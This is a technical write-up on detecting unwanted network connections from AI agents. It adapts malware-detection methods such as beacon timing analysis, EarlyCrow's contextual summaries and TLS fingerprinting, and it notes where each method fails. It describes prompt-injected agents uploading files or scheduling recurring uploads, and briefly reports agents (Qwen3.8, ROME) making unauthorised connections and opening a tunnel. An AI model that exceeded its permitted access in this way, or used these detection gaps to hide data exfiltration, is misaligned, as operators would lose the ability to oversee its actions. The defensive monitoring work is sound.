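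At most window lengths, precision was above 99.9% and recall above 90%. On CTU-13, an older public dataset with many short recordings, precision was just as high but recall was often below 60%. The shorter recordings contained too few contacts to establish a period, and the method classes every non-periodic group as harmless without passing it to XGBoost. Longer windows helped, and on CESNET-CC25 nearly all botnet flows fell into periodic groups as the window grew.

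The high precision is impressive given how much harmless periodic traffic an internet provider carries, and it depended on two steps. The periodogram selected candidates by their regularity, and the 44 statistics then separated botnets from harmless traffic such as update checks. Some of that separation may also come from how the team collected the data. The botnet traffic came from a laboratory and the harmless traffic from a provider's backbone, and Oškera and colleagues warn that timing may differ between the two capture points for reasons unrelated to malware.

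The programs they tested also contacted their servers often. The 14 Mirai captures together contain about 165 command flows per hour of recording. An implant that connected once every two hours would appear at most once in a 60-minute window, and the method would class it as harmless. The EarlyCrow paper, which presents a detector for APT malware, does not consider beaconing enough to find such malware.

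### Harmless agents also keep schedules

Analysts have long dealt with harmless beacons by listing exceptions. According to Active Countermeasures' *Beacon Analysis*, the most common false alarm comes from the protocol that computers use to set their clocks. This traffic resembles a simple implant's because a machine typically contacts a time server every 15 to 60 minutes and exchanges the same amount of data each time. An organisation knows which time servers it uses, so it can exclude them.

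Agent software also produces periodic traffic. OpenClaw, a program for running a personal AI agent, has a "heartbeat" that regularly prompts the model to check whether anything needs attention. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. Each heartbeat normally calls the model provider, even if the model finds nothing to report. An idle agent therefore connects at this interval day and night, unless its owner has set active hours.

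If the agent is busy when a plain heartbeat is due, OpenClaw skips it and waits for the next one. The gaps might then be 30, 30, 60 and 30 minutes, which gives a coefficient of variation of 0.40. A cut-off of 0.20 would miss this pattern, but a periodogram could find the half-hour cycle. A more sensitive method can therefore flag more harmless agents as well as more malware.

Claude Code can produce much shorter cycles. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes optional telemetry that the program sends to a collector the operator chooses. By default, it sends usage figures every 60 seconds and event logs every 5 seconds. Flow records will show an almost perfect beacon if the program reconnects for each report, but a single long flow if it reuses one connection.

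Users can also tell Claude Code to repeat a task, such as checking every five minutes whether a deployment has finished. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* explains that the program shifts scheduled tasks by up to 30 minutes so that users do not all call the service at once. The documentation calls this shift jitter, but it stays the same for a given task, so the task still runs at regular intervals. If the user sets no interval, the model chooses each delay, from one minute to one hour, and the timing may look random.

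Exceptions are harder to manage for these tasks than for time servers, because each task can involve a new destination. An agent told to watch a supplier's website will start contacting that site regularly the same day, and a static exception list will not include the site. The operator would have to update the exceptions from the harness's schedule. A blanket exception for the model provider is also risky, because it would hide malware that relays its orders through the same AI service. Limiting the exception to the harness's process would be safer, where a host sensor can identify that process.

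Agents' ordinary tool calls are probably a smaller problem, since the model's response time makes the gaps between calls uneven. Sohail tested this with RITA, treating a score of 0.8 or above as a signal to act. All the simulated agent traffic scored 0, which he attributes to irregular gaps. However, his simulated malware also scored 0, because RITA requires a minimum number of connections and the 60-second runs produced too few. The same shortage could explain the agents' scores, since a simulated agent with an average gap of 5 seconds would make only about 12 calls per run. Another simulated system that sent requests at regular machine speed also scored 0. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how RITA would score agents over a full day.

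One of the malware simulations sent about ten requests a second, but the sensor recorded fewer than 12 connections in a minute, presumably because the client sent many requests over each connection. A beacon that keeps its connection open appears in flow records as one flow with no gaps to measure, so the sensor would need to record packet times within the connection.

### Which unwanted agent connections have a rhythm

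An agent that follows a hidden instruction to upload a file may connect to the attacker's server only once. The test compares the gaps between connections, so it needs at least three connections, and no choice of cut-off or periodogram changes that. The test is also poorly suited to stray connections that an agent makes on its own initiative, such as the calls from Qwen3.8, which were rare, or the violations during ROME's training, which had no clear pattern in time.

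The test suits malware on the agent's host much better, because the malware may run for days, long enough to produce the dozens of connections the test needs. A server that runs only agents may be easier to check than an office laptop, because it has no email program or browser tabs refreshing in the background, and the operator knows what is scheduled to run. A regular connection that matches no scheduled task deserves investigation, even if the test cannot distinguish an attacker from a forgotten monitoring script.

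A persistent tunnel like the one ROME opened is one long connection while it stays up, so its duration is a better clue than its timing. If the connection drops or a firewall blocks it, a script may try to reopen it at fixed intervals, and the failed attempts will form a beacon. Some programs double the wait after each failure. Gaps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds have a coefficient of variation of 0.98, about the same as random arrivals. If the program caps the wait, the retries become regular once they reach the cap.

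A single malicious instruction could also make an agent beacon through its own scheduler. Claude Code and OpenClaw both let the agent create recurring tasks, so instructions on a web page might lead it to schedule an hourly upload. The timing test could detect the repeated connections after several hours, but the agent would already have sent several files. A new entry in the scheduler would warn the operator earlier.

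To catch any of these, the monitor has to keep its timing history for longer than one episode, because a ten-minute episode can contain at most one or two contacts from a program that connects every ten minutes. The operator should run the timing test on the combined records for each host, over days where possible, and then use each episode's network namespace to find which episodes were involved.

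## Use the context of a connection

Context tests do not need repeated contact, so an operator can use them where timing tests fail, such as on a single upload to a stranger's server.

*EARLYCROW* (Alageel and Maffeis, 2022) introduced EarlyCrow, a detector that combines many such tests to look for APT malware. An extended version, *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries*, followed in February 2025.

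### The malware EarlyCrow looks for

Alageel and Maffeis start from a threat model, a description of what the attacker is likely to do. It has four cases, which differ in how the malware finds its server and how it then communicates:

| | Malware contains the server's domain name | Malware contains the server's IP address |
|---|---|---|
| Communicates over HTTP or HTTPS | Case I | Case II |
| Communicates over raw TCP | Case III | Case IV |

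In Case I, the malware looks up the name in DNS and then connects. In Case II, it connects straight to the address, which avoids any detector that screens domain names. Malware that uses raw TCP sends data in its own format, without the requests and responses of a web connection.

In any of these cases, the malware may also open a fallback channel, a second route to its operator in case the first fails. For example, the server might send the malware another IP address to use alongside the original. A machine that contacts three servers after a single name lookup may be using fallback channels.

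EarlyCrow covers only Cases I and II. Alageel and Maffeis think the other two cases are hard to detect from network traffic alone without many false alarms, and that detecting them requires logs from the host. An operator should therefore not expect EarlyCrow to find an SSH tunnel like the one ROME opened.

### From packets to a contextual summary

EarlyCrow collects packets for a fixed window, such as ten minutes, and groups all the packets exchanged between one local machine and one remote server into a record called a PairFlow. Unlike an ordinary flow record, which covers a single protocol, a PairFlow covers every protocol the two machines used. It also keeps the time and length of each packet, so EarlyCrow can then calculate how long the pauses were, how often the machines reconnected and how much data moved each way.

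Grouping by pair would normally lose the name lookup, because the lookup goes to a DNS server instead of the destination. EarlyCrow therefore searches the capture for DNS responses containing the destination's address, and adds those responses and their matching requests to the PairFlow.

It then builds three profiles, which can cover days, weeks or months:

- The host profile describes one local machine. It includes how often the machine opens new connections, how many name lookups it makes per connection, and what share of servers it reaches without a lookup.
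- The destination profile describes how the whole network uses one server. It includes the number of machines that contact the server, the balance of data received and sent, and the length of the pauses.
- The URL profile describes the web addresses requested under one server name, including their length and the number of folders and parameters in them.

Of the 102 features in the full list, 50 come from the pair's own traffic, 13 from the host profile, 18 from the destination profile and 21 from the URL profile. Without decryption, EarlyCrow cannot use full URLs, response codes or user-agent strings.

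One of the host features is the mean time difference of sequenced connections (MTDSC), which is the average time between one new connection and the next. For a machine whose connections start at times t₀, t₁, …, tₙ:

MTDSC = (1/n) Σ (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ), summed from i = 0 to n − 1.

Connections at 0, 2, 3, 5 and 90 seconds have gaps of 2, 1, 2 and 85 seconds, so the MTDSC is 22.5 seconds. The times in the middle cancel out, so the formula reduces to (tₙ − t₀) / n. The MTDSC therefore depends on how often a machine opens connections and not on how evenly it spaces them, which the coefficient of variation measures. Alageel and Maffeis included the feature to find fallback channels, which malware tends to open long after its first connection.

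EarlyCrow combines the features of the pair with those of the profiles into a contextual summary, which a random forest classifies as malicious or legitimate. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and its answer is the one most trees give. One tree might first check whether the machine made fewer than three lookups, and then whether its average gap was longer than 20 seconds. Alageel and Maffeis avoided deep learning because it needs far more examples of APT traffic than they could collect.

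When the same pair communicates again in a later window, EarlyCrow updates the summary and runs the forest again. Each numerical feature becomes a weighted average of its old and new values. If the average pause was 40 seconds over three windows and is 80 seconds in the fourth, the new value is 50. A yes-or-no feature stays "yes" once it has been "yes", so a name lookup in the first window still counts an hour later. EarlyCrow recalculates the profiles less often, because each one affects many summaries. If the forest classifies a pair as malicious, the server goes on a blocklist.

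### Results on unseen malware

Real APT attacks are rare, and Alageel and Maffeis were unlikely to record several on a working network, so they ran malware in Any.Run, an online sandbox, in late 2019 and between April 2020 and January 2021. They repeated the runs until the malware's command servers became active. APT groups had used these malware families in 48 known campaigns. The rest of the data came from the Malware Capture Facility Project, a public collection. Both sources also supplied legitimate traffic, mostly web browsing. The measurements cover the first 15 minutes of each connection, the longest run the sandbox allowed.

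The harder of their two tests used 14 malware families that were absent from the training data. They built a baseline modelled on MADE, an earlier detector that works from web-proxy logs. They scored both detectors by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the malicious and legitimate classes. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The table gives the results for APT malware, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

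| Detector | Malicious pairs caught | Legitimate pairs flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyCrow, without decryption | 38 of 44 | 4 of 538 (0.74%) | 93.72% |
| EarlyCrow, with decryption | 37 of 44 | 4 of 538 (0.74%) | 93.02% |
| Baseline, without decryption | 6 of 44 | 0 of 538 | 60.29% |
| Baseline, with decryption | 22 of 44 | 0 of 538 | 82.33% |

EarlyCrow was slightly worse at finding malware than its macro F1 suggests, because the easier legitimate class raised the average. Its F1 score for the malicious class alone was 88.4% without decryption. It still caught 38 pairs where the baseline caught 6, which is a large improvement. Decryption did not help EarlyCrow with APT malware, but it raised the number of botnet pairs caught from 12 to 16 out of 19. With so few malicious pairs, one or two different outcomes would noticeably change any of these scores.

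*Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries* lists the results for undecrypted traffic by command server, combining APT malware and botnets. EarlyCrow detected 41 of the 55 servers. It found both Cobalt Strike servers and all five used by Empire, another tool popular with APT groups. It found only 7 of 13 servers for Emotet, 2 of 6 for OnionDuke and 1 of 3 for Zeus, and it missed the only StrongPity server.

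StrongPity did not use a fallback channel, and its traffic resembled legitimate traffic. EarlyCrow detected it only after decryption exposed features such as a web address ending in ".exe". The OnionDuke and Zeus servers that EarlyCrow missed were fallback channels that carried very little data. For malware, such misses may not matter much, because an analyst who finds one of the connections can clean the machine, which stops the others. EarlyCrow found at least one server for 13 of the 14 families. If an agent uploads a file only once, however, the analyst has no second connection to find.

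#### A problem with the average gap

MTDSC was one of the most useful features in the test that combined APT malware, botnets and legitimate traffic. The average gap was up to 73.7 seconds on 82% of hosts with APT malware, and up to 1.1 seconds on 82% of legitimate hosts. According to *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries*, a slow fallback channel affects this average even if the host has many ordinary browsing connections.

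The effect would probably be tiny, and usually in the wrong direction. A machine with an average gap of 1.1 seconds opens about 818 connections in 15 minutes. If malware adds ten more, the average falls to 1.09 seconds. The average rises only if the malware connects when the machine is otherwise quiet. An average of 73.7 seconds corresponds to about 12 connections in 15 minutes, roughly what one would expect from a sandbox running malware and little else. The feature may therefore have distinguished quiet machines from busy ones, and a harmless agent can run on either kind.

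### How the features would transfer to agents

Alageel and Maffeis did not test agents, so the conclusions below about each feature are inferences from comparing their figures with separate measurements of harmless agents. The table gives the values for some of EarlyCrow's strongest features. The first four rows come from the test data and the last two from the training data.

| Feature | APT malware | Botnets | Legitimate traffic |
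|---|---|---|---|
| Average time between new connections, for 82% of hosts | Up to 73.7 s | Up to 38.5 s | Up to 1.1 s |
| Name lookups per connection, in 90% of cases | Up to 2 | Up to 6 | Up to 19 |
| Average time between packets, in 95% of cases | Up to 0.335 s | Up to 0.46 s | Up to 0.005 s |
| Longest typical pause between data packets, in 90% of cases | Up to 104 s | Up to 124 s | Up to 168 s |
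| Data received for each unit sent | 3.35 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| Share of servers reached without a name lookup | 32% | 9% | 1% |

#### Long gaps and few lookups

A person who opens a news site triggers dozens of connections within seconds, for images, adverts and scripts, whereas an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model or for a local program. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex from the researchers' own laboratory. The average model response took about 13 seconds and the average tool call about 18. Shell commands such as builds and tests made up 76% of tool calls, and many such commands need no network.

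The agent took about four minutes on average to handle a user's request, and in that time it went through 8.8 rounds of calling the model and running tools, or one round about every 27 seconds. If it opened a connection for each model call and made no others, the average gap between connections would be about 25 times the 1.1 seconds in the table and well within the range for malware. The user's pauses between requests, half of which lasted more than about 1.4 minutes, would lengthen the average gap further.

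Other agents connect more often. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) describes tests of a personal assistant agent that opened 2.46 outside flows per task. Tasks averaged 11.4 seconds with no added network delay, so the agent opened a flow roughly every 5 seconds. This is still slower than the browsing in EarlyCrow's data.

The average also depends on where the sensor is. In the earlier example of a server with 50 simultaneous episodes, a sensor that treats the server as one host would record an average gap of about 0.13 seconds, and a few connections from malware would barely change it. A sensor in each episode's network namespace would record an average gap of nearly 7 seconds for the same agents. A threshold learned at one of these positions would be useless at the other.

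The number of name lookups has a similar problem. An agent may look up its model provider once and reuse the answer for many calls. When it fetches a page, it often needs only the text, so it may skip the images and trackers that make a browser look up more names. Its web searches may need no extra lookups if the provider runs them, as with Claude Code. A harmless agent could therefore make one or two lookups per connection, as APT malware does. If it uses an egress proxy, it may make none.

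Streaming adds to the resemblance. Zhu and colleagues measured a median speed of about 41 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If each packet carried one token, packets would arrive about 0.025 seconds apart, which is five times the upper value for browsing in the table but far below that for APT malware. Whether the forest would flag this traffic depends on where its trees' thresholds fall between those two values.

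Pauses between data packets were less stable, even for malware. For APT malware, the pause was at most 28 seconds in 92% of the training cases, but at most 104 seconds in 90% of the test cases. Since the pauses differ this much between two sets of malware, an operator should not rely on them to separate malware from agents.

#### Data received and sent

The APT malware in the training data typically received 3.35 times as much data as it sent, probably because attackers send more tools to a machine soon after infecting it. An agent might instead send more than it receives, because each call to the model usually resends the whole conversation, while the reply may contain only a few hundred words.

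The measurements seem to differ on whether agents send or receive more data. Kundu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* that a shopping agent and a general-purpose agent both sent more than they received. The personal assistant described by Bouazizi sent 176 kilobytes to the internet per task and received 354, about twice as much.

The two studies counted different traffic. Kundu and colleagues compared the sizes of requests and responses in the application. The assistant's figures cover all of its external network traffic, including packet headers and anything else it downloaded. An agent can send more than it receives on its connection to the model and still receive more than it sends overall.

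A rough calculation for a coding agent supports this explanation. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues analysed, the models read 294 tokens for each one they wrote. Server caching reduces the computing needed, but the client generally still has to send the text. In separate chat tests reported by Bouazizi, each input token took 4.4 to 5.4 bytes to send. Each streamed output token took 398 to 440 bytes, because the server wraps every small piece of text in labels and other data. At these rates, the client would send three to four times as much data as it receives. The estimate combines different models and software, and compression would change it, but it makes a reversal on the model connection quite plausible.

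EarlyCrow classifies each pair separately, so one harmless episode could produce several very different ratios. The connection to the model provider might look like data theft, and a package download, with its small request and large response, might look like malware fetching more tools. The general direction of the data would therefore be very weak evidence of either.

It would be more useful to compare each connection with the destination's own history, which the destination profile already records. If 200 episodes have downloaded pages from a documentation site and sent it almost nothing, a 2-megabyte upload to that site is suspicious, even though the same upload to the model provider would be routine. This comparison cannot help with a server that no agent has contacted before.

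The ratio may also change when a provider updates its service. Anthropic is testing a feature that stores the conversation, so that later requests contain only new messages. OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* describes a similar option, in which one connection stays open for many turns and the client sends only new input. Either would reduce uploads to the model. OpenAI's option would also reduce the number of new connections, which would lengthen the average gap. A software update could therefore cause many false alarms even though the agents were doing the same work as before.

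#### Connections to a bare IP address

Connections without an earlier name lookup should remain a good warning sign. In the training data, 57.9% of APT malware reached about a third of its servers by IP address alone, while legitimate traffic did this only about 1% of the time. Most websites, package registries and model providers publish domain names and may change their IP addresses at any time, so a developer has little reason to hard-code an IP address in an agent's tools. An agent's slow pace does not affect this sign.

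However, the sensor must be able to observe the lookups. If the agent's machine encrypts its DNS requests, or looked up a name before the recording began, ordinary connections will seem to have no lookup. The operator can solve the encryption problem by sending all lookups through their own DNS server and using its log. To catch earlier lookups, the operator must keep DNS records for at least as long as machines may cache an answer. On a network with an egress proxy, the operator should instead check whether the client's request to the proxy gives the destination as a name or a numeric address.

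Some connections to bare addresses are also harmless, particularly inside the network. A coding agent may test a program on another container, and software on a cloud server may request access keys from a fixed internal address. The operator can list the expected internal addresses and apply the test strictly to external ones. The access-key address deserves a separate rule, since Qwen3.8 often produced it in Cohere's tests.

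A bare IP address is better evidence of malware than of an agent following hidden instructions, because an attacker can put an ordinary web address in the instructions and the agent's tool will look up the name as usual. The Alibaba host that Qwen3.8 agents tried to contact also had a name. A named destination is therefore not evidence that a connection is safe.

#### Destinations that no other agent contacts

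APT groups try to infect as few machines as possible, so few machines on a network contact their servers. EarlyCrow's destination profile records how many machines contact each destination. For agents, the equivalent is the number of other episodes in which an agent contacted the same destination. A model provider or a package registry will appear in hundreds of episodes, while a server that an attacker set up to collect one stolen file may appear in only one.

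This feature should work best for agents with narrow jobs. The personal assistant that Bouazizi describes contacted only 28 distinct destinations in 200 tasks, few enough for an analyst to examine each new one. In a broader collection of tests with AI services, one capture contained 180 destinations. An agent that researches obscure questions will often visit sites that no other agent has visited, so for that agent a new destination is only weak evidence.

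The operator should therefore compare agents that do similar work. If 30 agents maintain Python programs and one of them contacts a file-sharing site that none of the others uses, the operator has a good reason to investigate. But the operator would expect an agent gathering sources for a history article to visit unfamiliar sites. In either case, a new destination is more suspicious if it receives more data than it sends, since reading a page requires only a small upload.

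A malicious server can also look popular. If a malicious version of a common package sends data to its author, every agent that installs it will contact the same server, which will soon look popular. Agents that run the same model may also share a stray destination, as the agents running Qwen3.8 did. Counting the different models, software versions and installed packages behind the contacts would help, because a destination contacted only by agents that share one of these stands out even after hundreds of contacts. Recording the date of the first contact would also help distinguish a server that became popular overnight from one that agents have used for a year.

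This feature also doesn't help detect data that leaves through an approved service such as GitHub, which is one of coding agents' most popular destinations.

### Train the detector on agents

EarlyCrow's random forest learned what harmless traffic looks like mainly from people browsing the web, so it associates opening connections in quick succession and looking up many names with harmless machines. An operator who installed it unchanged on a server for agents could expect many false alarms. Raising the threshold until they stopped would probably make it miss real malware too, because the forest would still be measuring how far a connection differs from browsing. The legitimate class in the training data needs to consist of agent traffic instead.

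Li and colleagues' dataset is a possible starting point. It contains 2,698 episodes of question answering, scientific research, programming and work in applications, excluding the episodes of cybersecurity misuse. Each episode ran in its own network namespace, but the dataset covers only five combinations of agent software and model, running on two cloud servers. An operator would still need to record several weeks of traffic from the organisation's own agents, including idle periods and scheduled tasks.

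Replacing only the legitimate class would mean that all the harmless examples came from agents and all the malicious ones from the old sandbox captures. The forest could then separate the two classes by whether a machine called a model provider. It would tend to classify malware on an agent's host as harmless, because the agent calls the provider all day. Alageel and Maffeis took some legitimate traffic from the same sandbox as the malware to avoid this kind of bias.

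The malicious examples should therefore also come from machines with working agents. In an isolated copy of the environment, the operator could record the following:

1. Agents doing their normal work, with nothing malicious present.
2. The same agents and tasks, with malware running on the host.
3. The same agents, with hidden instructions in a web page that tell them to upload a decoy file to a test server.

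The second and third recordings need different labels because they show different signs. Malware may connect between episodes and use bare IP addresses. An agent that follows hidden instructions may make a single connection with a normal lookup, and the forest may have to classify it from only the new destination and the direction of the data. If the operator puts both in one malicious class, a high score on malware could hide a failure to detect the agent's uploads.

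The test data must also be kept separate from the training data. Alageel and Maffeis kept infected hosts and command servers from appearing in both sets, and in the harder test they also kept whole malware families out of the training data. For agents, the operator should also keep whole tasks and at least one version of the harness out of the training data. Otherwise, the forest may score well by recognising a task or harness from training, without learning anything about unwanted connections.

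The operator should then measure the false positive rate again. The rate of 0.74% came from four mistakes on 538 legitimate pairs, mostly from browsing. Even that rate could produce more alerts than a team can investigate when agents contact thousands of servers a day. A change to the harness, the model provider's interface or the use of a proxy can suddenly alter the features. After each such change, the operator should record harmless episodes again and retrain if the false positive rate has risen.

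## Classify single flows by size, timing and handshake

A single-flow classifier turns each connection into a row of numbers and compares it with rows from known malware, known harmless software or both. *Unsupervised Detection and Clustering of Malicious TLS Flows* (2021) uses a large set of 90 features, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Features | Examples | Readable in TLS 1.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
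| Client's opening message | 11 | TLS versions, encryption methods, server name | Mostly |
| Server's reply | 9 | Port, chosen encryption method | Mostly |
| Certificates | 46 | Validity period, issuer, whether the server signed its own | No |
| Encrypted data | 24 | Bytes and packets each way, sizes of the first messages | Yes |

A long message takes several packets, so the researchers join consecutive packets going in the same direction and treat them as one message. They then record the sizes of the first three requests and the first three replies. An agent might send 400 bytes and receive 60,000 when it downloads a documentation page, but send 60,000 and receive 300 when it uploads a file of that size.

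The duration of a connection and the gaps between its packets are also easy to measure, but they can mislead a classifier. The researchers dropped timing because it depended too much on the server's location and on congestion. In their work on Cobalt Strike, Parssegny and colleagues also removed duration after finding that it strongly affected their results. The effect probably arose because their malware and its server ran in one virtual laboratory while the harmless traffic crossed the internet. An operator who wants to use timing should place the test server at a realistic distance when recording malicious examples.

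### TLS fingerprints

A TLS fingerprint condenses the ClientHello into a code that analysts can search for and share. Engineers at Salesforce developed an early method, JA3, in 2017. Althouse, in *TLS Fingerprinting with JA3 and JA3S*, explains that it takes five fields in order: the TLS version, the encryption methods, the extensions (optional features), the elliptic curves and the curve formats. For example, an old client might produce this string:

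`769,4-5-10-9-100-98-3-6-19-18-99,,,`

The number 769 stands for TLS 1.0. The client offers eleven encryption methods and no extensions, so the last three fields are empty. JA3 then uses the hash function MD5 to turn the string into a 32-character code. Any other client that sends the same values in the same order gets the same code.

JA3's dependence on order became a problem in 2023, when Google's Chrome browser began shuffling its TLS extensions for each connection. Chrome then produced a different JA3 code almost every time, according to SSL Insights' *JA3/JA4 TLS Fingerprinting Explained*. Zeek's *ja3* notes that Salesforce no longer actively maintains JA3. Althouse now maintains a successor, JA4, which sorts the lists before hashing them.

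Apache Traffic Server's *JA4 Fingerprint Plugin* gives this example of a JA4 code:

`t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_b186095e22b6`

An analyst can read directly from the first part that the client used TCP (t) and TLS 1.3 (13), named the server (d), offered 15 encryption methods and 16 extensions, and preferred the web protocol HTTP/2 (h2). The second part is a hash of the encryption methods. The third is a hash of the extensions and, according to Peakhour, the signature algorithms.

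Programs often share a code because a TLS library usually writes the ClientHello, and many developers keep the library's default settings. Programs written in Go therefore tend to match one another. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) lists the same code for Sliver, an attack framework, and Addigy, a legitimate tool for managing Apple devices. One program can also have several codes. The article lists four for Chrome, depending on the transport protocol and whether the browser is reconnecting.

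The server's reply can help separate programs that share a code. A server may answer different clients differently, but it answers the same ClientHello in the same way each time. Sliver's server and Addigy's server replied differently, so the client and server codes together distinguished the two programs. Althouse describes a test in which hired attackers used malware written in Python. The malware's client code was common on the network, but combining it with the server's reply singled out the malware. The attackers later moved to a new hosting company, domain and certificate, and the defenders detected them again immediately. Althouse gives no false positive rate for this method.

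### Clustering malicious flows

*Unsupervised Detection and Clustering of Malicious TLS Flows* tries to recognise particular kinds of malicious traffic instead of treating all malware as one class. The researchers took 972,000 recordings of suspicious programs from a commercial sandbox. They removed connections to the million most popular websites and connections that carried no data, which left about a million flows. An algorithm then grouped similar flows into 18,569 clusters, about half of which contained only one flow.

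The detector measures a new flow's distance from the flows in the clusters. It flags the new flow if the nearest clustered flow is close enough, and otherwise treats it as harmless. The clusters do not need malware family labels, which is useful because in 31% of them the researchers' labelling tool could not assign any sample to a family.

The researchers collected 35 million TLS flows from a research network with no known infections. On 111 days of this traffic, the detector raised 708 alarms, about six a day, which they report as a false detection rate of 0.032%. They applied the popular-site filter here too, and their figures imply that the rate is a share of the roughly 2.2 million flows that remained, not of all 35 million.

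This filter would probably discard an agent's traffic to GitHub, file-sharing services and the large model providers before the detector examined it, because these are all popular sites. An operator who removed the filter to cover these services could not expect the same rate.

In a comparison with Joy, a detector from Cisco, the clustering method flagged 2,241 of 427,535 harmless flows, or 0.52%. That is about 16 times its false-alarm rate on the research network, although this test used a different mix of harmless traffic. The method caught 92% of malicious flows, while the best version of Joy caught 78% with a similar number of false alarms.

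The same comparison exposed a problem with the training data. The sandbox mostly ran Windows 7, so 93% of its remaining flows used TLS 1.0, compared with less than 1% on the research network. When the researchers trained Joy with all the sandbox traffic labelled malicious, it flagged a third of the harmless flows, apparently because it had learned to recognise old Windows software. An operator could make the same mistake by training on Windows malware and harmless agents that run on Linux.

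Even where the researchers could read certificates, removing the certificate features raised the F1 score for clustering from 0.928 to 0.993 on a sample they had labelled by hand. Malware authors change certificates often and use free ones, so certificates tended to split groups that belonged together. The sizes and counts of the encrypted data alone scored 0.992, which is encouraging for monitoring TLS 1.3.

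### Carrying a classifier over to TLS 1.3

Later work had to deal with TLS 1.3, which hides more than the certificate. TLS sends data in units called records, whose lengths are readable. In TLS 1.2, a label on each record also shows whether it belongs to the handshake or carries application data. TLS 1.3 gives encrypted handshake messages the same outer label as application data, so an observer can no longer separate them by label.

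In *Extending C2 Traffic Detection Methodologies*, Barradas, Novo and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the sizes, directions and labels of the first 20 records in TLS 1.2 flows. The classifier caught every flow from Metasploit, a penetration-testing framework, when the malware used TLS 1.2 and a short certificate, but none when the same malware used TLS 1.3.

The team used the fixed order of the handshake to recover some of the missing information. The server sends its certificate after the ServerHello and before the client's first encrypted record, so an observer can add up the sizes of the encrypted records in that interval and subtract the expected size of everything else. For example, if the server sends a single record of 1,100 bytes, subtracting 17 bytes for the record's overhead and 132 for the other handshake messages gives an estimated certificate size of 951 bytes. The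 average error was 1.0%.

A classifier that used only this estimate caught all the Metasploit flows with short certificates, which are typical of servers that sign their own certificates. It caught none when the team gave the server a longer certificate chain. An attacker can evade it easily, and an attacker who collects stolen files through ordinary web hosting would probably evade it without intending to.

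The team's other classifier discards the records that appear to belong to the handshake and uses the sizes and directions of the first ten that remain. Trained only on TLS 1.2 traffic, it caught 93.87% of the TLS 1.3 Metasploit flows with short certificates and 93.21% of those with long ones. It wrongly flagged 0.22% of harmless flows in one test set and 0.58% in another. However, its training data included a small share of Metasploit's TLS 1.2 traffic, so the 93.87% shows that the classifier can recognise familiar malware in a new version of TLS, but is little evidence that it can detect unfamiliar malware.

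The same classifier flagged 3.65% of TLS 1.3 flows on a university network, or roughly 200,000 alerts in 15 hours of recording. The team did not know how many were malicious, but that many alerts would be unmanageable without further filtering. They attribute the volume to legitimate applications missing from their training data. These would have included AI agents, since the harmless examples came mainly from automated visits to websites.

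The certificate classifier flagged far fewer flows, 0.87%, and helped uncover a real incident when the team noticed that some of the flagged names looked machine-generated. VirusTotal, which combines verdicts from many security companies, did not list the server as malicious at first, but several companies flagged it within days. The classifier based on application data missed this malware because the server usually sent the first message, whereas the client did in most of the malicious training examples.

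Barradas and colleagues designed both methods to work without the server's name because they assumed Encrypted Client Hello would become widespread. However, padding would disrupt both by changing the record sizes.

### Detecting Cobalt Strike when it imitates a website

In 2025, Parssegny and colleagues studied malware whose traffic is designed to look normal. An attacker using Cobalt Strike can choose a profile that makes the implant's requests look like visits to a particular site. The team used popular profiles that imitate Amazon, the restaurant chain Smashburger and the code library jQuery. They recorded the implant's traffic as it carried out commands such as listing files and taking screenshots, and scripted real visits to the same sites.

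Their features come from NetFlow, a standard format for flow records that many organisations already collect. A random forest classifies each flow. If the flow's server name or address matches a site that a known profile imitates, the method uses a model trained on that site's traffic. Otherwise, it uses several models trained on general traffic. The table shows the results for HTTPS with the more detailed version of NetFlow:

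| Malware's profile | Harmless traffic for comparison | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Visits to Amazon | 99% | 98% |
| Amazon | General HTTPS | 99% | 87% |
| Smashburger | Visits to Smashburger | 100% | 100% |
| Smashburger | General HTTPS | 100% | 91% |
| Default | General HTTPS | 100% | 95% |

Knowing which site the malware imitates helped because the classifier had less varied traffic to handle. Separating sent from received data also helped. With an older version of NetFlow, which combines the two, precision for the Amazon profile against general traffic fell from 99% to 88%. The imitation was also imperfect, because the implant's check-ins had a fixed minimum size when the server had no commands waiting, which made them easy to identify.

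The models did worse on recordings of four real attacks from 2023, perhaps because the attackers had used other profiles. When the team trained new models on those recordings, the F1 scores rose to between 92% and 98%. The features can therefore separate Cobalt Strike from general traffic once the defender has examples of the attacker's profile, but the detector may miss a new profile.

A more serious limitation for agents is that the imitated sites mostly send data to their visitors, so an implant sending out stolen data stands out. Parssegny and colleagues plan to test profiles that imitate uploads to cloud storage and video calls, which they expect will better show how well the method works. An implant that imitated calls to a model provider would be a similarly hard test, because an agent uploads long conversations all day.

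### The same client makes permitted and unwanted requests

An agent may use curl both for a permitted download and for an upload triggered by a hidden instruction. The same library writes both ClientHellos with the same settings, so the connections normally have the same fingerprint. This is also true of two requests from one Python or Node.js program. Sohail found that his Python client's fingerprint identified it as a program rather than a browser, but a compromised agent would have had the same fingerprint as a harmless one.

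Adding the server's reply would help only if the attacker ran recognisable server software. If the stolen file goes to an ordinary website, the reply will look ordinary too.

Sizes and directions have much the same weakness. The detectors above work because an implant and its server follow their own protocol, with typical message sizes. An agent's unwanted upload follows the protocol of whatever site receives it, so it may produce the same sizes and directions as a permitted upload, a problem that more training data cannot fix.

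An observer who can see more of the connection can get better results. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, had six web-browsing agents visit test sites. The researchers could distinguish every agent from human visitors and from the other agents, but they combined the handshake with web headers and browser details that only the website could collect. Knowing which agent made a request also does not reveal whether its operator wanted it.

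### Look for clients that the agent's image does not contain

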